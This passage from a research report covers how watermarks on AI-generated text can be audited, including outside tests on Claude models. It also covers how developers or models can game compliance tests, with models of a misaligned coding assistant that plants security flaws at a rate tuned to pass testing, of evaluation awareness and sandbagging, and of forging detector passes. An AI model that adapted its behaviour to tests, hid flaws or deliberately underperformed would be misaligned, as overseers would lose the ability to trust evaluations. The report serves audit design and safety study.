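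A low threshold can be sensible. A platform that only flags posts for review may accept a 2% false-positive rate, but a university that punishes students based on the result should not. The detection rate is misleading when the provider reports it without the false-positive rate, or measures it at a lower threshold than the released detector uses. Certifiers should ask for both rates at the released detector's threshold.

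### Detectors that wrongly deny or assert origin

A provider that runs the detector also has a stake in some of the results. If its chatbot wrote a defamatory article or a fraudulent email, the provider may prefer a finding that the text did not come from its model. If it suspects that a competitor trained a model on its output, it may prefer a finding that the text did come from its model. The choices it made when setting up the detector could affect the result in either case.

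Delbianco and colleagues show how easily a detector can wrongly rule out a model as the source of a text. Their detector gives one of three results: the evidence supports a watermark, does not support one, or is inconclusive. They set it up by scoring examples of marked and unmarked text. The detector rules out "marked" if a new text scores lower than about 90% of the marked examples, and rules out "unmarked" if it scores higher than about 99% of the unmarked ones. If it rules out neither or both, the result is inconclusive.

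This detector should wrongly report no watermark for about 10% of marked texts. In the simulation, it did so when the examples used to set it up resembled the texts it was tested on. When it was set up with unedited examples and tested on marked texts with 15% of their tokens replaced, the error rate rose to between 80% and 99.8%.

This failure can happen without anyone tampering with the detector. A provider naturally sets up its detector with clean output, which is the easiest to collect. The detector then does well in tests on more clean output but fails on the edited text that people are likely to dispute. When the researchers used examples with the same amount of editing, the rate of wrongful denials returned to about 10%, and many doubtful texts were classed as inconclusive instead. At about 400 tokens, roughly half of all texts were inconclusive.

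Inconclusive results are less misleading than false denials, but they would be common at the lengths the Code covers. For 200-token texts with 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked texts, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. A provider could avoid responsibility by returning "inconclusive" too readily, which is another reason to ask for the abstention rate.

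A detector can also wrongly suggest that a model wrote a text, either through a false positive or because the model only edited a person's work. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the provider calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results. Someone who is wrongly accused can therefore challenge the result only through the provider. The Code requires providers to supply digitally signed detection results on request, but the signature shows only that the provider issued the result, not that it is correct.

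The rules on access create a further conflict of interest. The Code lets providers restrict a text detector while it is unreliable, so Delbianco and colleagues observe that a provider may lose some control over the detector by improving it. The provider's decisions about development and testing also affect how reliable the detector becomes. Restrictions can still be legitimate, because an unreliable public detector could lead to many false accusations, and unlimited access could help people defeat the watermark.

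When Anthropic announced its marking plans in August, PPC Land reported that no public detector existed. By early December, Anthropic was offering one in a private preview to regulators, journalists, researchers, certain other organisations and selected businesses. It says it plans to widen access, but for now an ordinary reader or a student accused of using AI cannot run the check.

### Opportunity and conduct

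There appears to be no documented case of a provider gaming a watermark check. Neither Nemecek and colleagues nor Delbianco and colleagues report one, so their evidence is about whether providers could game a check, not whether any have. Anthropic volunteered that six of its models may produce unmarked text at certain settings. This is mildly favourable evidence about conduct, because a company trying to inflate its apparent coverage would have had good reason to leave it out.

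The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The duty has applied to new systems for only four months and to older ones for a few days, and few people outside the providers can run the detectors. Even if an outsider found a large gap between the reported score and the actual detection rate, the gap might come from an entropy cutoff chosen to keep code working or from a detector set up with clean text. An investigator would probably need the provider's internal records to show that it intended to mislead.

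## Whether outsiders can verify a watermark claim

Anthropic first disclosed its plan to watermark Claude's text in a help page published on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). In a longer explanation on 14 August, Anthropic said new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's tournament scheme. It said the watermark had no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers, added no hidden characters, and could not be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. The watermark would apply worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it by region.

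Readers can check very little of this while Anthropic's text detector remains in private preview. Anthropic's free public checker reads only the signed metadata on files. Claims that the watermark could be removed were no easier to check. Nemecek and colleagues report that a removal tool collected more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

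### Three classes of claim

Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims in this dispute by what it would take to settle them. The public can already test some of them. For example, anyone can check Claude's text for hidden characters by examining it one character at a time. Inspections so far support Anthropic on this point.

Outsiders cannot verify other claims without the vendor's help. A researcher testing whether the watermark makes Claude's answers worse would need answers to the same prompts with and without it, but customers cannot switch it off. Google has made this kind of comparison on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no difference in user feedback, but it ran the study itself and published only the totals.

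A third kind of claim can only be verified by institutions that don't exist yet. One example is Anthropic's claim that its watermark cannot identify a user. The published SynthID-Text method does not put user information in the text, but a provider could give each customer a different key and then try each key on a text to identify its source. To rule this out, an independent auditor would have to check how the provider creates and assigns keys, and nobody is accredited to do that.

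Much of the public argument confused evidence about the watermarking method with evidence about the product. For instance, Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open models and found no measurable harm to prose. This makes harm to Claude's prose less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Claude's settings may differ.

Nemecek and colleagues say a vendor could easily produce matched answers by changing one setting, so they regard the lack of such evidence as the vendor's decision. They are probably right that this would be easy. But a researcher who received the answers would still have to trust that both sets came from the model customers use, so some claims in the second class may also need an independent auditor.

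### Testing for a watermark without the key

The classification leaves out a more basic claim, that the watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check this for Claude using only prompts and answers. He started from a presence test that Gloaguen and colleagues published in 2025 and validated on models they had watermarked themselves.

The test looks for a side effect of the watermark. The key and the few tokens before a word determine which words the watermark favours, so it should favour the same words whenever those tokens recur. The auditor asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random fruit from a list of four. Ten openings ("I ate", "I chose" and so on) and nine numbers make 90 combinations, and the auditor samples each one several times. A model may choose plums more often after "I picked" than after "I ate", so the auditor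 compares each result with the usual result for that opening. If there is a watermark, a particular number should shift the choice of fruit in the same direction whatever the opening.

The test's score, S, runs from 0 to 10. It is high when one number shifts the choice in nearly every opening and another number hardly ever does. To find out how high S could get by chance, the auditor shuffles the 90 results thousands of times and recalculates S each time. If the original S is higher than chance can plausibly explain, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that there is no watermark. S was 9 on a small open model with SynthID-Text and 1 on the same model without the watermark.

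Desyatirikov ran the test in September 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1, the only model that Anthropic then listed as watermarked. He tried ten configurations, varying the length and type of the context, the list of fruit, the way he sent the requests, and whether the model wrote a paragraph first. The test did not reject the null hypothesis in any of them. One configuration was uninformative because the model chose pears in 612 of 628 answers. In the other nine, S was never above 2.

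The test found no sign of a watermark in Claude, but a small software detail could produce the same result even if Claude had one. SynthID-Text's public code leaves a word unmarked if the few tokens before it have already appeared in the same answer. Desyatirikov changed his open model's code so that it also checked for repeats in the user's prompt. The test asks the model to copy a number from the prompt, so the number now counted as a repeat and the model chose the fruit without the watermark. S fell from 9 to 1, although the watermark still worked elsewhere in the text. More samples would not have helped, because the test measures the choice of fruit, which no longer carried any signal.

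A provider might have a good reason to write its code this way: to avoid marking text that a user pasted in and the model repeated. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works like this. The test can also miss a weak watermark. It missed a version of SynthID-Text with only one tournament round in 87% of trials, even with 1,000 samples per combination. With two rounds, ten samples were enough to detect the watermark every time.

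### False alarms and an inconclusive result

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the number would first appear in the model's answer. One version described the number in words, as in "twelve copies of the digit 3". That version detected the watermark on the open model, but it also reported one when the watermark was off, because mentioning a digit made the model more likely to choose certain fruits.

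Another version of the test asked for two lines, each with a number and a fruit. In half of the requests, the second line repeated the first line's number, which should switch the watermark off for the second fruit. A difference between the two kinds of request would suggest a watermark. This version worked correctly on the open model, but on Claude it gave a positive result for both Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time. The wording of the request also affected the first fruit, which came before anything could have repeated. Fable chose bananas on the first line in 42% of answers when the numbers were the same and 13% when they differed.

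The final version used nine forty-digit numbers that differed only in their last digit. Each prompt showed one number with a space after every digit and asked the model to write it without the spaces. Before collecting the data, Desyatirikov set out what would count as a detection. The test had to find an effect in Fable at the 1% level and no effect in the unmarked Haiku at the 5% level. The models' choices also had to stay varied, and their refusals had to be unrelated to the number shown.

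The test did reject the null hypothesis for Fable, with an S of 4, while Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, another unmarked model, both scored 1. Fable chose kiwis about 70% of the time when the number ended in 1 or 2, but only 19% to 24% of the time when it ended in 3, 5 or 6. However, its safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and first-round refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. A filter that removes some answers more often than others could create a pattern like this, so the planned decision was inconclusive. The rejection also depended on how the test estimated random noise. With another published method, the result fell just outside the 5% level.

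The size of the effect couldn't confirm a watermark either. After adjusting for the openings, the share of answers naming Fable's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 points for Haiku and 12 for Sonnet. But when Desyatirikov ran the same test on a larger open model with no watermark, the share varied by 59 points.

The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added watermarks to its older models. On 8 November, Desyatirikov sent the September prompts to Sonnet 5 again. The variation had risen from 12 points to 47, the pattern across digits closely matched Fable's, and the model refused none of the prompts. Two newer models that Anthropic had watermarked from launch showed much the same pattern. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also listed as watermarked by then, still showed almost no sign of it. Anthropic's warning about altered settings doesn't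 explain this, because the audit used the default settings.

Desyatirikov thinks a watermark with keys shared between models is the most plausible explanation. That seems right, since a natural bias toward certain digits is unlikely to have appeared in Sonnet 5 within two months and matched another model's. But Sonnet's result was also inconclusive under the plan for the November test, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it changed anything else about the model in the meantime.

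A null result from a test like this can mean that there is no watermark, that the watermark is weak, or that the auditor is looking in the wrong place. A rejection of the null hypothesis can come from a watermark, a pattern in the model's ordinary output, or a filter. Auditors therefore need controls to interpret either result. The most useful control is testing the same model before and after marking, but for the models on Anthropic's list, only people who saved answers from before the marking can still do this. Auditors who expect a provider to introduce a watermark should collect answers to a fixed set of prompts before it does.

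The method might also help with the claim about tracing users, by showing whether customers share one key or have separate keys. If the pattern across digits depends on the key, two customers could run the same test on the same model and compare their patterns. Different patterns would suggest different keys, but matching patterns would be weaker evidence of a shared key, because the provider could still use separate keys for other customers. Nemecek and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic in holding that no outside test can tell one shared key from a separate key for each customer.

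### VOW: checking the detector's answer

Even a conclusive presence test would not show whether a particular text carries the watermark. Checking a text requires the key, which normally means using the provider's detector. An outsider must then give the provider the text, which may be confidential, and trust the result even though the provider may have a stake in it.

Luan and colleagues designed VOW to remove both problems. It uses a green-list watermark, and an audit works as follows:

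1. Before using the watermark, the provider signs and publishes a setup record. This contains a public key that matches the secret watermark key, the exact statistical test and its threshold, and a statement of which outputs the provider will mark.
2. The auditor splits the text into pairs, each made up of a token and the two tokens before it, and drops any duplicates.
3. The auditor blinds each pair, which means scrambling it with a random number that only the auditor knows, and sends the results to the provider's detection service.
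4. The service applies the secret key to the blinded pairs and returns the results. It also returns a proof that it used the key named in the setup record for all of them.
5. The auditor checks the proof, removes the blinding and learns which pairs are green.
6. The auditor counts the green pairs and runs the published test.

Blinding works because the auditor's random number and the provider's key can be applied in either order. The auditor turns a pair into a value h and raises it to a random power r. The service raises the result to its secret power k, and the auditor then undoes r:

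((h^r)^k)^(1/r) = h^k

The service receives only h^r, which could have come from any pair. The auditor gets h^k, which it could not calculate without the key k, and a hash of this value determines whether the pair is green. The calculations use a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out k from the results.

Half of all pairs should be green in unmarked text, so an auditor checking 200 pairs would expect about 100 green ones. A positive result at VOW's strict threshold, which has a nominal false-positive rate of 10^-5, would require roughly 130. At that threshold, VOW detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts. For a 500-token text, the computation took 62 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and the two sides exchanged about 13.5 times as much data as the text contained.

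The provider can refuse to answer, but the auditor's checks will detect any false answer. The auditor can keep a record of the exchange. A court that has this record, the text and the published setup can repeat the whole calculation without using the key or contacting the provider.

A dishonest auditor could still mislead by submitting only a short excerpt to make a negative result more likely, or by trying several setup records and reporting the one that gave a positive result. Luan and colleagues therefore say that the audit's rules should fix the text and the setup record in advance. They also show that someone who lacks the key but has detailed, repeated access to a detector can use its answers to assemble a text that passes. Providers could normally watch for suspicious queries, but VOW hides the queries from them. This drawback of VOW's privacy is a good reason to limit who can use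 such an interface and how often.

VOW also can't show that a provider marks its output faithfully. The setup record contains the provider's promise to do so, but the proof shows only that the service evaluated one text correctly. If a provider quietly stopped marking half of its output, VOW would return correct negative results for the unmarked texts, and an auditor who found those texts online could not tell why the results were negative.

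### Public-key detection and PVMark

Public-key detection lets outsiders check a watermark without the provider's help. The provider uses a private key to embed a cryptographic signature in the text, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Luan and colleagues tested one such scheme and found that it needed about 1,000 tokens of text, at which length it detected 97.4% of marked texts. With the watermark, a small model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 81% to about 1%. Ordinary editing also broke the signature. Luan and colleagues designed a rival scheme and tested only one implementation of this one, but the need for long text comes from having to fit a whole signature into it.

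*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) leaves detection with the provider but makes the provider prove that it ran the detection correctly. The provider publishes a commitment to its key in advance. When it checks a text, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof that shows, without revealing the key, that it used the committed key and counted the favoured tokens correctly. Anyone can then verify the proof in under two seconds. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the fastest version took about 30 seconds to generate the proof with a green-list watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text.

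| | VOW | Public-key detection | PVMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works out the result | The auditor, with help from the provider | Anyone | The provider |
| Does the provider see the text? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it be used with SynthID-Text? | No | No | Yes, after changes to the marking code |
| Main drawback | The provider can refuse to take part | Needs long texts and harms their quality | Slow, and the text is not private |

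PVMark is the most relevant of the three to current products, because Google and Anthropic both use SynthID-Text. They would have to change how the watermark generates its random numbers, since proving the usual functions takes too much computation, but they could keep the rest of the scheme. VOW suits a company that wants to check its own confidential documents. To use it, Google or Anthropic would have to switch to a watermark that alters word choices more, and Luan and colleagues found that this makes a model somewhat worse at maths and coding.

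All three methods make the watermark test result for a single text more trustworthy. To learn how much of a provider's output carries a watermark, someone has to collect that output and test it.

### Surveys of marked output

Researchers have done this on a small scale for images. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made at least two images with each of 50 widely used image generators at its standard settings. They saved the images as an ordinary user would, then checked them for identifying metadata, C2PA records and the two kinds of invisible watermark that had a public detector. They also read each system's documentation and any available code.

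The researchers found machine-readable marks on 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark (one used both). Eight out of ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, a much higher share than among the rest. Many of the others had built products on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Those two companies use an open-source watermarking library, but the researchers could not find its watermark in many of the products built on their models. A developer's own marking is therefore weak evidence that products other companies build on its model are marked.

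Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. The survey could easily have missed others that did the same, because it checked so few images from each system. A system that marked half its images at random would have a one-in-four chance of marking both images in a sample of two. The 38% could be too low, because the researchers could not detect secret watermarks that providers had not mentioned. It could also be too high, because they counted a system as marked if its documentation said so, even when they could not confirm it.

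A newer review, *AI Watermarking* (2026), describes marking as limited but growing, and most common for images. It names Google, Meta and Amazon as the only companies known to have deployed imperceptible watermarks by September 2025. That list looks incomplete, since Rijsbosch and colleagues had already detected such a watermark in Stability AI's own product.

Both sources describe the situation before the European marking duty took effect in August 2026, so neither measures compliance with it. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection tool, so someone could repeat the survey now. A similar survey of text would be much harder, because providers keep their text detectors private or restrict access to them. For text, the public mostly has to rely on lists that providers publish, such as Anthropic's table of 19 models.

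### Designing a faithful-marking audit

Luan and colleagues say checking whether a provider marks its outputs faithfully typically means sampling the outputs it promised to mark and comparing the detection results with that promise. They don't work out the details, but the evidence so far suggests how an auditor could do it.

The provider should first declare in writing which models, products, settings and types of content it marks. The auditor then collects answers covertly, through ordinary customer accounts. The sample should cover the chatbot, the programming interface and any cloud partners, at default and altered settings. It should include long essays, short replies, summaries, translations and code, in several languages. The auditor should test all the answers unedited.

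A low detection rate in this sample would not prove that the provider had left any answers unmarked, because detectors can miss marked text. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, a detector caught only 39% of marked 200-token answers. The auditor therefore needs the provider to generate a comparison sample from the same prompts, under supervision and with the watermark on. Delbianco and colleagues likewise recommend that an auditor take the labels "marked" and "unmarked" from controlled generation logs, not from another detector.

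Suppose the detector flags a share t of the supervised sample and a share f of unmarked text. If the provider marks a share m of what it gives customers, the detector will flag a share D of the covert sample, where

D = m × t + (1 − m) × f, so m = (D − f) / (t − f)

If t is 39%, f is 1% and the detector flags 20% of the covert sample, then m is 19/38, or 50%. With 1,000 covert answers, the margin of error on m is about 6.5 percentage points, ignoring any error in t and f. The auditor could be confident that either much of the output was unmarked or customers were getting a weaker watermark than the supervised sample had.

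For code, this calculation can be useless. If the detector flags 3% of marked code and 1% of unmarked code, the margin of error with 1,000 answers is about 43 points either way. But the auditor knows that all the answers came from the same provider, so it can add up the evidence instead of judging each answer separately. Suppose a green-list watermark raises the share of green tokens in code from 25% to 26%. The average z-score would be only 0.3 for a passage of 200 tokens, but 23 for a million tokens. If the excess of green tokens in the covert sample were half that in the supervised one, the auditor could estimate that half of the covert code was marked, to within about nine points. As with a single text, it should count each repeated combination only once.

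To do this, the auditor needs the detector's scores. Nemecek and colleagues note that current public interfaces give only a verdict, and they want vendors to release the score too. VOW would give an auditor more information, since it shows which pairs are green.

The auditor must also be sure that the detector is reading the watermark, because a provider that keeps copies of its answers could recognise the auditor's samples and report a mark that was never there. VOW prevents this by hiding the text from the provider, and PVMark by requiring a proof. With an ordinary detector, the auditor could run the software under supervision on a computer that has no access to the provider's records.

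Delbianco and colleagues add rules that would make the results harder to dispute. The auditor should set error rates separately for each language, subject, length and model version, and choose these groups before seeing any results. Each group needs enough examples, and under their method a false-positive limit of 1% requires at least 99 unmarked texts. The groups should also account for entropy. In their simulation, two sets of texts had the same length and amount of editing, but the detector could not decide on 5% of one set and 52% of the other because their entropy differed. The published certificate should list the failures and the types of content that the watermark does not support.

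Nobody appears to have published an audit like this for a deployed text watermark. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's private preview, so someone with access could attempt a simple version for Claude's prose now. They would learn much less about the code Claude writes without scores from the detector or a supervised sample from Anthropic.

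## What a passed test tells a certifier

How much more a certifier should trust a developer for passing a test depends more on how often non-compliant developers pass than on how often compliant ones do. Gaming helps non-compliant developers pass more often, which makes a pass weaker evidence of compliance. This applies to both refusal tests and watermark checks.

### How gaming lowers the value of a pass

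Suppose that 80% of the developers who apply for a certificate meet the requirement, and that these developers pass the test 95% of the time. A developer that does not meet the requirement passes 10% of the time if it takes the test honestly and 95% of the time if it games the test. Let g be the share of non-compliant developers that game. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a developer who passed is compliant:

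P(compliant | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × (0.10 + 0.85g))

For 1,000 applicants, the results are:

| Non-compliant developers that game | Compliant developers that pass | Non-compliant developers that pass | Chance that a passer is compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 20 | 97% |
| Half | 760 | 105 | 88% |
| All | 760 | 190 | 80% |

If every non-compliant developer games the test, the certifier learns nothing from a pass, because 80% of the developers that pass are compliant, the same share as among all applicants. The certifier learns nothing from a fail either, because only 20% of the developers that fail are non-compliant, which is also their share of all applicants. When nobody games the test, 82% of the developers that fail are non-compliant.

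Repeating the test does little to fix this. If half of the non-compliant developers game and the certifier requires everyone to pass the same kind of test twice, the chance that a passing developer is compliant rises only from 88% after the first test to 89% after the second. The second test removes most of the non-compliant developers who passed the first by luck, but the gamers pass again, so further repeats would never raise the figure above 89%. A second test that the gamers could not game, such as a well-hidden audit set, would raise the chance to almost 99%.

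In practice the certifier doesn't know g, which probably rises with the value of the certificate. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses signals that people can manipulate by spending effort or money, when some are better at it than others. It finds that as the stakes rise, observers learn more from the signal about who is good at gaming and less about the trait they care about. A test that worked well as a voluntary benchmark may therefore work worse once a developer must pass it to enter a market.

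### Making cheating too expensive

A certifier can also choose the pass mark with gaming in mind. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, worked out the best test when the tested party can secretly falsify the test's inputs, using emissions defeat devices as an example. In their model, the further the faked result is from the truth, the greater the burden on the tested party, which can include engineering work, expected fines and damage to reputation.

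If faking is expensive enough, the best test sets a pass mark above the real requirement, which every compliant developer will reach and no non-compliant one will. Suppose the requirement is a true refusal rate of 95%, a certificate is worth $10 million to a developer, and each percentage point of faked score costs $2.5 million. No developer will fake more than four points, so the certifier sets the pass mark at 99%. A developer at 94% would have to spend $12.5 million to reach it, more than the certificate is worth, while a developer at 96% would have to spend only $7.5 million.

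As a result, even compliant developers near the requirement must cheat to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call such falsification productive because it leads to the right decisions. A real developer might instead raise its true refusal rate, which would be better. But one that wouldn't cheat and couldn't improve would fail despite meeting the requirement.

If each faked point cost only $1 million, a developer at 94% could fake a perfect score for $6 million, so no pass mark would keep it out. The best test may then approve some honest non-compliant developers at random. Giving the developer at 94% a 40% chance of approval would remove its reason to fake, but a regulator would struggle to defend this in public. If faking is free, a test gives useful information only if it can detect the faking.

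AI developers can probably cheat on tests more easily than car makers can. In the contamination experiments described earlier, a modest amount of extra training on leaked test items raised scores by tens of points. Deterrence would therefore have to come mostly from the risk of getting caught and the penalty that follows.

### A score that still limits harm

A different approach is to design a score that gaming cannot improve. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) did this for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a platform shows. British and European regulators increasingly use measures of how much harmful content these systems show as evidence of compliance.

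Suppose an auditor uses a detector to give each item a platform recommends a harm score from 0 to 1, then averages the scores. The platform may have several versions of the same harmful video, with different captions or thumbnails. If the detector scores one version much lower than the rest, the platform can lower its average by recommending that version, even though viewers still see just as much harmful content.

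Burnat and Davidson's solution is to group equivalent items and give every item the highest score in its group. The auditor publishes rules for which changes, such as a new spelling or a paraphrase, preserve meaning. One of their example groups contains four sentences that express hatred of women in different words. Switching between versions in a group then doesn't change the platform's score, so the platform can improve its score only by recommending less from the high-scoring groups.

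The new score also limits how much harmful content the platform can be showing:

H ≤ M/α + η

H is the true share of recommendations that are harmful, and M is the platform's average score after the regrouping. To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. The last term, η, allows for errors in the grouping and labelling. If there are no errors, every harmful recommendation adds at least α to the total, so M must be at least α × H.

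In the paper's main example, the detector gives the original versions of three harmful items scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90. Each has an altered version that scores between 0.10 and 0.15. The platform passes if its average is at most 0.20. Burnat and Davidson calculated what a platform would show if it wanted to maximise its own benefit while passing:

| How the auditor scores each item | Guaranteed limit on the harmful share | Harmful share the platform would show |
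|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 2.0 | 100% |
| The average score in its group | 0.421 | 14.6% |
| The highest score in its group | 0.235 | 7.4% |

With the highest score, α is 0.85 and the limit is 0.20/0.85, or 0.235. If the auditor scores each version separately, the lowest score of any harmful item is 0.10, so the limit is 0.20/0.10, or 2.0. That limit rules nothing out, because a share can't exceed 1, and the platform can pass while showing only harmful content.

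The pattern was the same in 500 randomly generated sets of items. On average, 100% of the platform's recommendations were harmful when the auditor scored versions separately, and 11.6% were when it used the highest group score. The simulations used no real platform's data, and the researchers gave every harmful item a low-scoring version, so the results show how much damage such gaming could do, but not how often platforms have the opportunity.

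The guarantee also depends on everyone accepting the groups. If a group mixes harmful and harmless items, a single label will be wrong for some of them, and the platform can concentrate its recommendations on those. Burnat and Davidson therefore reject the usual practice of reporting labellers' average agreement. The auditor must check the labels item by item, or measure an error rate that holds for every item. That could take a lot of work on a large platform.

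The detector must also recognise at least one version of every harmful item. If the best score in some harmful group were only 0.05, the guaranteed limit would be 4, and the auditor should report that group as uncertified. The method doesn't cover new versions that the platform invents outside the published rules, or lobbying over those rules.

An auditor could apply the idea to refusal tests by grouping rewordings of a request and failing the whole group if the model helps with any of them. A developer would then gain little from fitting its model to one wording. But the guarantee would not hold for chatbots, because a platform chooses among items that the auditor can score in advance, whereas chatbot users can write requests that nobody has tested.

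### What repeated audits add

Many rules require monitoring after release as well as a test before it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a compliance figure 12 times, which would take six years at the half-yearly pace the EU sets for the largest platforms. A higher figure looks better. The simulated firm can misreport in five ways:

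- **Delay:** It reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** It adds five percentage points to every report.
- **Cherry-picking:** It makes five slightly different estimates and reports the highest.
- **Attrition:** When the true figure is below 40%, it bases the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds five points.
- **Off-audit drift:** It reports honestly when an audit is due and adds five points the rest of the time.

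In an audit, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap is larger than

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the reported figure and n is the number of cases behind it. For a reported figure of 50%, the margin is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A five-point exaggeration therefore stands out in the larger sample but not in the smaller one.

The table shows the average number of reports, over 30 runs, that the firm filed before the one that exposed it. Runs without detection count as 12. The minimum-sample policy audits every third report and also flags any based on fewer than 500 cases. The escalating policy starts with two scheduled audits and checks every later report once a gap of more than four points appears.

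| Strategy | One audit | Every third report | Four random reports | Minimum sample | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

More frequent audits catch steady exaggeration sooner, but they don't help against a firm that shrinks its sample. In the attrition case, the escalating policy increased audits to eight in response to the gap, but it never flagged the firm because the gap stayed within the smaller sample's wider margin. A minimum sample size solves that problem, though it would also flag an honest firm with few cases to report.

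No policy detected drift between audits, because the firm knew all the audit dates in advance, even the randomly chosen ones. When the researchers kept the random dates secret, a firm that exaggerated every time and one that guessed the dates were both caught in all 30 runs. Those firms were easy to catch, but with four secret audits among 12 reports, a firm that exaggerated only once would escape two times in three, and one that exaggerated three times would escape about one time in four. Repeated secret audits are therefore better at limiting how much a firm cheats than at catching every instance.

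Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. An honest firm with ordinary sampling noise had about a 5% chance of being flagged in one audit, but a 17% to 20% chance of being flagged at least once in four. A stricter threshold lowered the four-audit chance to between 4% and 7%. When every third report was audited, the stricter threshold also delayed the detection of cherry-picking from 2.7 reports to 4.2.

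The simulation assumes that the auditor can find out the true figure whenever it audits. Finding the true figure is usually the hard part of checking an AI developer's safety claims. Burnat and Davidson also chose the strategies by hand and gave the firm no profits or penalties, so the results show which audits can fail against which strategies, but not which strategies a real firm would choose.

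### Modelling a test and the deployment after it

Game theory can include those choices. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. In the paper's example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write code with security flaws. The company gives the assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if it finds no such flaw. After release, the company uses the assistant 10,000 times.

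In a simple safety case, a certifier might assume that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw 1% of the time, whatever the situation. Such an assistant would almost certainly fail at least one of the 1,000 tests. If the assistant passes them all, a certifier who started with a 50% estimate that it was misaligned could lower that estimate to less than 1 in 20,000.

That conclusion depends on the assistant not adapting to the test. If it can always tell when the company is testing it, it can behave perfectly until release, and a pass is no evidence of how it will behave afterward. The same problem arises with a model that has perfect evaluation awareness or a developer that has a reliable defeat device.

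Now suppose the tests look exactly like real use. The assistant must choose one probability, p, of planting a flaw, and use it throughout. If it values only the flaws it plants after release, it will choose the p that maximises

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing every test, and the second is the number of flaws it would then plant. Its best choice is p = 1/1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing and then planting about ten flaws. A pass lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%, which is far less reassuring than 1 in 20,000.

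In this model, running more tests would not catch more misaligned assistants. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, a misaligned assistant would plant flaws less often, so it would still have about a 37% chance of passing. It would also plant only about one flaw after release instead of ten. The extra tests would reduce the harm, but a pass would not be much better evidence that the assistant is aligned.

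The 37% figure is also sensitive to what the assistant values. If it valued doing an honest job after release even a thousandth as much as planting a flaw, the formula implies that it would never plant one. Nobody can measure a system's preferences that precisely, so the figure should not go into a real safety case. Kovařík and colleagues present their models only as illustrations.

Some clues only sometimes reveal whether an assistant is being tested. Real use may sometimes contain something no test could, such as news from after the tests were written. An assistant that behaves well until it sees such a clue will pass however many tests the company runs. If only the tests contain clues, an assistant may take the absence of a clue as a sign of real use and misbehave, so a sufficiently realistic test can catch it. A developer therefore needs to know which clues appear only in real use as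 well as which appear only in its tests.

Evaluators may also fail to recognise harm when they see it. A misaligned assistant could plant only flaws that look like honest mistakes, and no number of tests would expose it if the evaluators always took them for mistakes.

A safety case that relies on tests should therefore state and defend its assumptions about:

- whether the system could adapt its behaviour to the test
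- whether it can tell tests from real use, including by clues that appear only in real use
- whether the evaluators would recognise the harmful behaviour
- what the system, or its developer, stands to gain from release

*Declare and Justify* (2024) similarly proposes that, under regulation, developers should identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations in any safety plan. A published case from Google DeepMind shows why this is useful. Google DeepMind argued that test results could show that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this argument is circular. Even modest awareness would give a model the means and the incentive to do badly on the tests deliberately, so a low score shows that the model lacks the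 ability only on the assumption that the model already lacks it.

The objection is sound for tests that only observe behaviour. It is weaker if the developer has also tried to train the model to perform better, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandbagging experiment, because that training may bring back a hidden ability.

Assumptions can also stop being true after release. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), work on alignment safety cases rarely treats them as something to maintain throughout a system's life. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings list the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when an important condition fails. For example, a certificate that assumes a model cannot recognise its tests would lapse when someone shows that it can.

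### Whether a weak certificate is better than none

Supporters of imperfect tests argue that they still catch careless developers and make cheating more expensive. Brundage and colleagues' four proposed levels of audit show what can be expected for a given amount of access:

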